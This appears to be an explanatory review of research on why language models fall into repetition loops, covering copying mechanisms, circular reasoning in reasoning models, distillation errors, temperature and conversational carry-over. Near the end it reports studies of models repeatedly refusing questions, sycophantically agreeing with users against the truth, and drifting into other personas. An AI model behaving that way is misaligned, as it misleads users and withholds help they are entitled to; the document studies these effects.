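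Penalties that the software applies to repeated text have a similar drawback. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular method which penalises a model for continuing a passage that has already appeared, lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Derivations constantly reuse expressions, so a penalty on copying interferes with them.

### Is there one circuit for loops?

If a single mechanism kept loops going, researchers should find the same few components involved each time. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, looked for such components in Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when they write long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for all the rest.

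The team ranked components by their influence on the loop, then permanently altered the model's weights. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of one neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 runs used to choose that neuron. In 96 new runs, the same change only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4. Changing two neurons reduced it to 1, but the model also left more lists incomplete.

Across four Gemma models, the chosen edits reduced the number of new runs that looped from 46 to 12 out of 384. The edits changed two neurons in one model, three in another and 1,062 in a third. In the fourth, the team disabled three of the 3,840 small sub-networks that divide up the feed-forward computation, but disabling random ones worked about as well.

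The rankings also changed from one loop to another within the same model. When the team repeated the search on six other loops per model, the most influential layer never matched the one they had found first. In the smallest model, they switched off the three neurons that most favoured the loop. Four of the 13 loops remained, and the model settled on different constellations in different runs. Other neurons could apparently sustain loops too. These results are good evidence that parts of the network help sustain loops, but they give little support for a single location where the model gets stuck.

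### Turning repetition features up and down

Sparse autoencoder features might isolate the cause of repetition more cleanly than single neurons do. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for features that make GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B repeat themselves.

They first found that the middle and final layers did most to favour another "Jack" over "Jackson" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack". They then steered with each feature in the two strongest layers of each model and scored the resulting text for repeated words from 0 to 1. They called a feature a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4.

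The table gives the scores on questions that ask for lists, which tend to cause repetition. For comparison, the team also amplified the same number of randomly chosen ordinary features.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Ordinary features up | Repetition features up | Repetition features down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
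| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The rise in the fourth column was nearly guaranteed, because the team chose these features for increasing that score when turned up. The features that appeared in more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics, rather than repetition itself. A model steered hard towards names may repeat them for the same reason that Golden Gate Claude kept mentioning the bridge. The score also counts single repeated words, so a text can score highly by dwelling on one subject without looping.

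The drop in the last column is better evidence because the team didn't select the features for producing it. Turning the features down reduced repetition that arose without steering. Turning them down changed little on ordinary factual questions, where there was less repetition to begin with.

### One loop, several causes

If repetition had more than one cause, that would explain the differences between models and between loops. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested this in *Repetitions are not all alike* by making the same model produce the same loop in two ways. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and their main results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

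In the natural condition, the researchers gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts and always took the most likely next token. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. In the copying condition, they took each repeated passage out of its original context and gave the model two copies of it. The model then continued with the same loop, so any internal difference between the two conditions could not come from a difference in output.

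In the natural condition, the model already gave the repeated tokens high probabilities in the first cycle. In the copying condition, the probabilities started much lower and rose sharply once the context held two copies of the passage. Part of this gap comes from the design, because Mahaut and Franzon chose natural prompts that made the passages likely to follow, while the isolated passages had no such prompt before them. In later cycles, the probabilities were high in both conditions.

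They then measured how strongly each attention head favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions. In the natural condition, these heads reached full strength only after two cycles, about when the text contained enough repetition to copy. Natural loops may therefore start and continue for different reasons.

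Other heads differed between the conditions. One head in layer 8 strongly promoted the loop in the natural condition but counteracted it in the copying condition, while one in layer 10 promoted it only in the copying condition. Nearly all the heads also contributed slightly to natural loops. In the copying condition, most heads contributed almost nothing, and a few counteracted the loop more strongly with each cycle.

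The two kinds of loop also responded differently to randomness. When the researchers put several copies of a passage in the prompt and sampled the next tokens, the model usually produced the same passage again in the copying condition, even at high top-p thresholds. In the natural condition, it often kept repeating itself but changed what it repeated. For example, a loop about a free download of a Mortal Kombat film became a loop about a Justice League film. Someone who checked only whether the original sentence had gone could therefore wrongly conclude that randomness had stopped a natural loop.

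These results show that the same words can come from different internal activity. They don't show that the heads are separate causes, because Mahaut and Franzon measured the heads' outputs without removing any. The two conditions were also much more alike in the smallest model. There are still good reasons to expect several causes. Mahaut and Franzon cite earlier work in which models fell back on repetition when they were unsure of an answer, but models can also repeat a sentence because they are very confident in it. Training matters too, since Li and co-authors found in 2023 that models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text.

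### What happens without the repeated text?

If a loop continues because the model copies visible text, hiding that text should end the loop. The closest test comes from *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A model stores what attention needs from each earlier token in a cache, and deleting a token's entries hides it from every later token. When LoopGuard detects persistent repetition in the output, it deletes the entries for the repeated passages.

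The team tested two models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, at temperature zero on long prompts designed to cause loops. With the full cache, 93.5–100% of runs got stuck in a loop until the 2,500-token limit. LoopGuard reduced this to 1.3–2.7%, and the average run then ended by itself after about 1,300 to 1,500 tokens.

LoopGuard also removes some of the other context, which could have helped to break the loops. Results from two rival methods make this less likely, because both discard context and 97–100% of runs still looped. One method keeps the first few tokens and the most recent text, so a current loop stays in the context. The other keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are often the repeated ones. Discarding context therefore did little to stop the loops unless the repeated text was removed too.

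But a typical run needed about five interventions, so the model usually began repeating again after a deletion. An internal pull would explain this, especially if the model returned to the same sentence. So would the prompts, which were written to cause loops and remained partly visible to the model. The entries for the remaining tokens could also have carried traces of the deleted text, because the model computed them while that text was still there. To separate these explanations, researchers could delete only the repeated copies, recompute everything that remains, and check whether the model returns to the same words.

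Some models return to the same token from many starting points when they can see almost no text. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) let 17 models see only the last two tokens, with no prompt, and always took the most likely next token. In eight models, between 33% and 100% of 96 random starts ended in a token that repeated forever, and one token, often a line break, accounted for most of these endings. This passes the convergence test for an attractor, even though the models had almost nothing to copy. Pythia models did this but GPT-Neo models of similar size didn't, although both had trained on the same collection of text, so something in the trained networks made the difference.

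The result doesn't carry over to normal use. With 16 tokens of context, four of the six models tested never ended up repeating a single token, whatever the starting point. A nine-token prompt was also enough to change the outcome greatly.

For ordinary loops, the evidence favours copying over a pull that exists apart from the text. Repetition makes even random strings more likely to be repeated, the neurons and attention heads identified so far promote whatever is already in the context, and deleting the repeated passages usually stops the loop, at least for a while. A long loop can still behave like an attractor if the text is counted as part of the system. In the copying condition, the model returned to the same passage despite random sampling, much as a process returns after a small push. It did so at least in large part because its context already contained many copies of the passage.

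## Why do reasoning models go round in circles?

Copying explains much of word-for-word repetition. But reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also go in circles by returning to a rejected idea in new words. Induction heads have much less text to match when the wording changes, so these loops are a better place to look for attractor-like internal states.

### How common the loops are

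In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems meant to provoke loops, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are calculations to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and finding roots by repeatedly improving a guess. The other four are route planning, the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The researchers instructed the models to write out every step.

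The team counted two kinds of loop. In a number loop, the same digit or group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, the same sentence or group of sentences keeps repeating. The open models in this table ran at temperature 0.6, and the last two models ran with their developers' default settings and reasoning switched on.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
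|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Number loops appeared in every kind of model, but statement loops were rare outside reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each had a loop rate of 0.3%, or two problems out of 700.

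Some of the number loops may not be failures. The team says it set the limit at 500 tokens because no problem needs more than 500 digits, but one of its published examples is to calculate the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would count as looping by this definition. Another example is a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model can describe the pattern instead of listing the moves, but the instruction to skip nothing pushes it towards a list it can't finish.

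The rates were far lower on less contrived questions. The 7-billion-parameter model looped on 2 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths competition, and on 7.5% of 200 graduate-level questions. Claude and Gemini didn't loop on either set.

The newest results come from programming. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models up to 32,000 tokens per task at temperature zero. On several combinations of model and test, more than half of the runs ran out of tokens while still reasoning. Of the runs that ran out, 94% contained a loop. Among runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered, 99% had no loop.

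This result can't show that a model never leaves a loop once it is in one, because the loop detector finds only loops that were still going when the reasoning stopped. The detector takes the last 64 characters of the reasoning, finds their previous occurrence, and traces the repetition backwards from there. If a model looped for 5,000 tokens, broke out and solved the problem, the detector would record no loop.

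Difficulty mattered more than the length of the answer. Overflow was common on competition programming problems and generally rarer on practical tasks that used many software libraries. It was also common in several models when they had to work out which input would make a short program return a given output. The answer is short, but finding it can take a lot of trial and error.

All the open models in this study date from 2025, as do Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these rates don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

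### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues examined two models in detail, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. One measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it is nearly certain:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two tokens each have a 50% probability, the entropy is 1 bit, while a split of 99% and 1% gives 0.08 bits. The entropy rose and fell during normal reasoning, then dropped almost to zero when exact repetition began.

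The team also compared the activations of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a sentence, in successive cycles of a loop. The activations became more alike with each cycle, until they pointed in nearly the same direction and the distance between them was almost zero. Simple classifiers could tell activations in a loop from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy. The team describes the growing similarity as a collapse of the internal state and calls the loop nearly inescapable.

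But a model computes its activations from the text. By the tenth cycle, the word "But" follows the same few hundred tokens as it did in the ninth, so its activation should be nearly the same whatever started the loop. The gradual rise in similarity also fits this explanation. The first two cycles have different contexts, because the first follows ordinary reasoning and the second follows the first. Later cycles have more and more identical text before them.

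The fall in entropy is also weak evidence, because repetition makes even a string of random words highly predictable. A useful control would be to paste the repeated passage into an unrelated context and measure the entropy and the distances again. If both fell there too, the fall would be an effect of reading repeated text.

Attention is a better candidate for a cause, because it is how the repeated text reaches the next prediction. In both models, most attention went to the first few tokens and the latest ones, a pattern the team calls V-shaped. This does no harm in normal writing, since many models attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they are, and recent text usually matters most. In a loop, however, the recent text consists of copies, so much of the model's attention goes to the text it is already repeating.

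Xu and colleagues, who built LoopGuard, show why the pattern then stays the same from cycle to cycle. Many current models encode position in such a way that the attention score between tokens t and i depends on their contents and on the distance between them, t − i. Suppose that the text repeats every P tokens. Moving both tokens forward by P leaves the distance unchanged and the contents nearly so:

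score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P)

When a model repeats a 20-token sentence, token 120 attends to token 115 almost exactly as token 100 attended to token 95. The attention head retrieves nearly the same information and promotes nearly the same next token. Xu and colleagues call the result an attractor, but their derivation starts from text that already repeats, so it explains how a loop continues but not how the model entered it.

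### Circling in meaning before circling in words

The strongest internal evidence in *Circular Reasoning* is that the model's sentences began to cycle through the same few clusters of activations well before it repeated itself word for word. To find the clusters, the team took each looping run, averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence, and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by those averages. These early sentences differed in wording, so identical text can't explain their similar activations. The team also plotted the activations in fewer dimensions, but the clusters don't depend on those plots.

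The sentences in these clusters were mostly expressions of doubt. One cluster from the 14-billion-parameter model contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". The team compared 50 looping runs with 50 others and found that the frequency of words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" peaked at unusually high levels just before a loop, as did the model's attention to earlier uses of them.

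Duan and colleagues describe the model at this stage as trapped in a "semantic attractor". Another possible explanation is that the model has no new approaches to try, so it repeats the same few and each attempt resembles the last. The earlier attempts also remain in the context, so the model can reuse their content without copying their wording. Deleting those attempts and recomputing the activations would show whether the sentences return to the same clusters without them. The published plots of these clusters show only runs that ended in loops, so it isn't clear how often successful reasoning passes through a similar phase.

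A warning system that the team built gives a rough idea. It uses a classifier to score each sentence by how much its activations resemble those in loops, then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the score of sentence i, and r is the average score in normal runs. One strange sentence raises the total briefly, while a steady series of them pushes it over a threshold. In eight models, the system warned of 64–76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began, but it also raised false alarms in 24–34% of the runs that didn't loop.

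Something usually changes before the words start repeating, but the same change is also common in normal runs. The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal runs. If only 5% of runs looped, and the system caught 74% of those and raised false alarms in 24% of the rest, then in 1,000 runs it would catch 37 loops and raise 228 false alarms. Only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

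In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish excessive reflection, in which a model keeps revisiting similar points in different words, from looping with identical text. In five models, attention began to look abnormal before the repetition started. When their system detected this, it moved the balance of attention between the prompt and the model's own text back towards normal, and reduced attention to tokens the model was overusing. The share of runs that looped fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

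This is causal evidence that attention contributes to the loops. The size of the effect suggests that other causes matter too, or that the correction was incomplete. One of the detector's three inputs is the length of the output so far, so some of its accuracy may come from very long answers being more likely to be loops.

Duan and colleagues found that one short sentence was usually enough to get a model out of a loop, even with the repeated text still in the context. After they interrupted loops with "Conclude now and provide the answer.", 11 models finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 58–80% of number loops. Two models with clear results on statement loops did so in 70% and 80% of cases. However, the team interrupted statement loops after only three repetitions, when self-reinforcement had barely begun. They also counted a run as a success if the reasoning ended, whether or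 not the answer was right.

Twist and colleagues did check the answers. They forced the model to answer by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker at a fixed length. With a moderate limit, one 7-billion-parameter model trained for programming gained almost 20 percentage points in accuracy. In many of its failed runs, the model must have already done enough reasoning to write a correct program, or needed none, but the loop kept it from writing one.

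### When the right step is hard to learn

A different line of work starts from training. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 attempts per problem at each temperature. They counted an answer as a loop if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared at least 20 times. When they loosened the rule to 10 repetitions of a 10-gram, nearly all the additional answers they checked were false positives, such as a derivation that reused one long expression.

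Several of the models had learned by distillation, in which a student model trains on text written by a stronger teacher. At temperature zero, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The team therefore attributes the gap to errors in learning, meaning systematic differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student learns.

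Harder problems also produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems, because they more often reached an answer and then kept repeating lines that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". A loop that begins after a model has settled on an answer probably needs a different explanation from one that begins because the model can't find an answer.

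Within each family, smaller models looped more. The looping rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 37% for the 32-billion version. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found the same trend in failed AIME attempts, where models often resumed from a step they had already rejected. Duan and colleagues saw no clear link between size and total looping, which combined two opposite trends. From the 8-billion to the 32-billion version of Qwen3, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3%, while number loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%.

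Pipis and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain how a learning error can create a loop. In their example, five kinds of situation can arise in a proof, all equally common and each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7 and an easy, circular one, such as restating the problem, with probability 0.3. The student can't tell the five situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities for all of them.

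Training rewards the student for matching how often each step occurs overall. Each of the five forward steps is correct in only a fifth of the situations, so it gets 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14. The circular step occurs in all five and keeps its full 0.3. In general, with n situations and a probability p for the circular step:

P(circular step) = p

P(each forward step) = (1 − p)/n

The student still gives 70% of its probability to moving forward, but splits it among five options, so the circular step is now the most likely single choice. At temperature zero, the student always takes it. With these numbers, confusing three situations is enough, since each forward option then gets about 0.23 (0.7 ÷ 3), less than the circular step's 0.3. If restating the problem leaves the student in the same situation, it will restate the problem again.

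A real transformer has its earlier restatement of the problem in its context, so it might learn to do something else. To test this, the team trained a small transformer on a maze. A path led from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Picking the right branch is hard for a transformer to learn from such examples, while jumping back is easy.

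At temperature zero, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter branches, which made the right choice easier to learn, the model solved nearly every maze and the loops disappeared.

As a real case, the team used a problem about pairing letters on which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck, repeating that each pair is in alphabetical order. They cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. At temperature zero, the student looped in all five continuations, while the teacher made progress in all five. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a key insight, compared with 1 of the student's 50.

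In this experiment, both models read the same half-circular reasoning and only the student got stuck, so the text alone can't have kept the student stuck. The experiment covers just one problem, though, and the teacher has about 20 times as many parameters as the student. The result would also fit an internal pull that exists only in the student, but the calculation above produces the same behaviour without any pull, from probabilities that the student learned badly.

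Distillation doesn't always make looping more common. In *Circular Reasoning*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15% of the problems, about half the rate of the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

### Making the same mistake again

In some loops, the model makes progress and then undoes it. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, derived a contradiction from it, started again, and made the same mistake. It did this several times.

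Pipis and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a maze where nothing was hard to learn. In the training examples, the path took one of the five branches at random, returned to the start if it reached a dead end, and again took a branch at random. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 20%. The trained model was within a few percentage points of that.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable branch, even if that branch is at 21% and four others are just below 20%. Its most probable branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so it kept returning to the same dead ends. It entered its most visited branch about 12 times in an average run and solved only 44% of the mazes. If the errors had changed at random from one visit to the next, the model would have tried different branches and soon found the goal, even at temperature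 zero.

The team concludes that the errors are partly built into the probabilities that the model learned. Having chosen a branch earlier in its own text might make the model more likely to choose it again, but such copying cannot fully explain the pattern. The second-ranked branch was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and at temperature zero the model never takes its second choice, so it had no earlier choice of that branch to copy.

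Among the loops in these studies, this one is the closest to an internal pull that doesn't depend on copying. The same kind of situation leads to the same preference even when more text precedes it. But the team measured probabilities rather than activations, and a slight, stable bias is enough to explain the result.

The loops were easy to prevent in training. When the examples slightly favoured branches that the walk had not yet tried, the model never returned to a dead end at temperature zero and solved every maze. (The team later found that a padding error had affected its maze experiments, and retrained the models. The numbers here are the corrected ones.)

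### Why temperature helps but doesn't cure

Developers often recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. Temperature T works by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For the student that gives 0.3 to the circular step and 0.14 to each of five forward steps, this gives:

| Temperature | Circular step | Correct step |
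|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

At temperature 1, the student soon leaves the loop. The randomness lets it use what it has already learned but doesn't teach it anything new, so it still takes the correct step only 14% of the time, compared with the teacher's 70%. It goes in a wrong direction 56% of the time.

In the mazes, how much a higher temperature helped depended on the kind of error the model made. When the training examples also explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect student's. It solved 72% of the mazes within the limit, while a perfect student would have solved nearly all of them. When the errors were only slight preferences between equally good branches, raising the temperature fixed the problem. The model then solved about 99% of the mazes, and at temperature 1 its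 walks were as long as a perfect student's. On the AIME, the small students fell between these cases. Their loops largely disappeared at high temperatures, but their answers remained much longer than the teacher's.

Duan and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depends on the kind of loop. As they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 and then to 1, statement loops in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 61% to 45% and then to 4%. Number loops fell from 31% to 17%, then only to 15%. In Phi-4-reasoning, number loops rose from 20% to 39%. The team also changed how many candidate tokens the model could choose from, so temperature doesn't account for all of these differences.

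Different causes could explain the contrast. In a statement loop, many continuations are plausible at each "But" or "Wait", so a little randomness can send the model somewhere new. In a long row of zeros, randomness may have little effect because the next zero may be close to certain, and it may even be correct.

### Chaos or a cycle?

If a reasoning model were settling into an attractor such as a fixed state or a cycle, small differences between two runs should fade. Jaca and colleagues found that they usually grow, and argue that reasoning is chaotic. A chaotic process stays within bounds but never settles, and two nearby paths separate exponentially:

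d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

Here d₀ is the initial distance, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, small differences grow. If λ is 0.1 per token, the distance grows by a factor of about 2.7 every ten tokens.

The model didn't follow this curve well, because the distance usually jumped at the first differing token instead of growing smoothly. The team concludes that λ can't be reliably estimated overall because the model chooses discrete tokens. The results show that the model is sensitive to tiny changes, but not that it is chaotic in the textbook sense.

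The team drew recurrence plots to look for returns to earlier states. These are square grids with a dot at row i and column j if the activations at tokens i and j are close. A process that cycles forever produces long, unbroken diagonal lines, because each stretch of its path matches the stretch one cycle earlier. At the model's last layer, the team mostly found short, broken diagonals, which means the activations came near an earlier stretch of their path, followed it briefly and moved away. Regular grid patterns appeared when the model wrote something with a fixed format, such as a list of suggestions.

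The plots also contained solid blocks, the closest thing in this study to a model being stuck in a region. The activations stayed in one part of the space during a block, then left abruptly, often when the text changed subject. A model that represents its current subject would produce such blocks without being stuck. The number of dots doesn't measure how often the model returns, because the team set the cut-off for "close" so that a fixed share of pairs, 3% or 5%, always counted.

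The team interprets the path as moving on a chaotic attractor, a bounded set that it never leaves and on which it never exactly repeats. This interpretation shares only the word "attractor" with the attractor account. If all of a model's normal reasoning takes place on one such set, being on it can't explain why one run gets stuck and another doesn't.

Yet the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, looped in 76% of its AIME answers when Pipis and colleagues tested it at temperature zero. Both groups used that temperature, but Jaca and colleagues allowed about 3,100 tokens and Pipis and colleagues allowed 30,000. The same network can evidently be very sensitive to small changes at one point and lock into a cycle at another. Jaca and colleagues disturbed the prompt at the start of each run. Disturbing the activations in the middle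 of a loop would show whether the sensitivity disappears once the text repeats.

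## How does a conversation's history hold a model to one manner?

A model can get stuck without repeating the same words. In a long chat, it may refuse one question after another, keep agreeing with the user, or stay in a character it took on earlier. The cause could be an internal state that pulls the model back to the same behavior, or it could be that the model rereads the conversation.

### From one reply to the next

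In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), Simhi, Barez and colleagues tracked three behaviours: factual errors, refusals, and sycophancy (going along with the user at the expense of the truth). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on two sets of questions for each behaviour. For each model and question set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns at temperature zero, ordering the questions so that each was close in topic to the one before. They marked whether each reply showed the behaviour, mostly by searching for phrases such as "I can't".

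From these marks they built a transition matrix, a table of how likely each kind of reply is after each other kind. Here is an invented example for refusals:

| | Refuses next | Answers next |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After an answer | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The measure is the trace, the sum of the two probabilities of repeating the last behavior, which in this example is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. In the long run, this model refuses two-thirds of the questions. A model that refused just as often but had no memory of its last reply would have 0.67 and 0.33 in both rows, giving a trace of 1.

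The carry-over is the difference between the chance of refusing after a refusal and the chance of refusing after an answer. Here those chances are 80% and 40%, so the carry-over is 0.4. If only the latest reply matters, the effect of one refusal is multiplied by 0.4 each turn, falling from 0.4 to 0.16 to 0.064, and to about 0.01 after five turns. In the real conversations, replies from two and three turns back also had some effect, but much less than the latest one.

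The table gives the team's results, averaged over the three models except in the last column.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different history (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
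| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

When similar questions followed one another, every trace was above 1, and refusals carried over the most. The team tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets that did not include refusals, and their traces ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

A high chance of repeating a behaviour is not enough to show carry-over. On Natural Questions, the models made an error 74% of the time after an error and 62% of the time after a correct answer. The team describes the 74% as errors reinforcing errors, but most of it is due to the questions being hard.

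### The angle between two behaviours

Simhi and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models by recording the activation at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the layers. For each behaviour, they averaged these activations over replies that showed it and over replies that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34–67° for refusals, 15–28° for sycophancy and only 6–14° for errors.

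Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to accompany higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). The team calls a model with a large angle and strong carry-over "geometrically trapped" because it has further to turn before its behaviour changes.

Much of the correlation comes from differences between the three behaviours, since refusals score high on both measures and errors score low on both. The angles may also simply reflect how the responses begin. At the first token of a refusal, the model is about to write something like "I'm sorry", which is unlike the start of an ordinary answer, whereas a wrong answer may begin much like a right one.

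The results from the shuffled conversations count against the trap explanation. When the team put the questions in random order, the angles hardly changed, but the average trace fell to 1.06. If a wide angle held a model in place, it should still have done so when the topic changed.

Simhi and colleagues also expected that when a trapped model's behaviour did change, its activation would turn only part of the way. On average, it turned through 77% of the angle. It turned through 94% on SORRY-Bench, where carry-over was among the strongest, but only about half on TriviaQA, where carry-over was among the weakest. If the model were trapped, the activation should have turned less where carry-over was stronger. The team acknowledges that these results are mixed.

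### A trap or just the text?

Part of the carry-over in the ordered conversations comes from the questions themselves. Two similar requests for something dangerous will probably both get a refusal, even in separate chats. Asking each question in its own chat, then calculating the trace in the same order, would show how much of the carry-over the questions explain.

In a related test, the team compared Llama's replies to the same question after different histories (last column of the table above). History still mattered, but the carry-over was only 0.03 to 0.20. For the two sets of refusal questions, it was 0.17 and 0.05, compared with almost 0.6 in the ordered conversations, although the figures for the ordered conversations are averages over three models.

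These findings don't distinguish an internal trap from the influence of earlier text, because whenever the previous reply was a refusal, its words were also in the context. The researchers measured activations without changing them, and they note that their correlation doesn't establish a cause.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for GPT-5.2 replies that wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with a method called UMAP, then later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. The model kept a UMAP setting in the new code, which introduced a bug. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies for problems of this kind, and it flagged about 14% of them.

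The researchers then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. They left the user's messages unchanged and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carry-over in any of the 96 new replies. In one, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier messages, calling them "unrelated garbage text".

So the problem came from the content of the earlier replies, not the length of the conversation. But a perfect score was likely anyway, because an error can hardly carry over from a reply that is no longer there, and some of the flagged errors might have disappeared if the model had answered again with its history intact. The test is more convincing for habits such as ignoring a correction, which the model could have repeated even without its old replies.

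### The Assistant Axis

After training, a chatbot normally plays one character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Combining these with 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role, and another model checked which replies were in character. The team averaged the activations over the in-character replies to get one point per role, and did the same for replies that the model gave as itself. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was near the professional end.

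The team then defined the Assistant Axis as:

v = average(default Assistant) − average(fully played roles)

The further an activation extends along v, the more Assistant-like the model is at that moment. Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. With steering, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

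The axis seems to exist before chatbot training. The role averages in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in the finished version, and steering base models along the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

The direction differs between languages, however. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the Chinese axis was on average about 59° from those of 29 other languages, which were typically about 38° from one another. An axis taken from English replies could therefore be a poor measure of a conversation in Chinese.

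### Which conversations move a model

To see how the models moved along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This persona drift happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user.

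The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

That is plausible, but these numbers aren't enough to show it. If each position depended only on the latest message, the change between two replies would depend on both messages, but the prediction used only one. The simulated user was also responding to the model, so its messages reflected the earlier conversation. Giving the model the same message after several different histories would be a better test.

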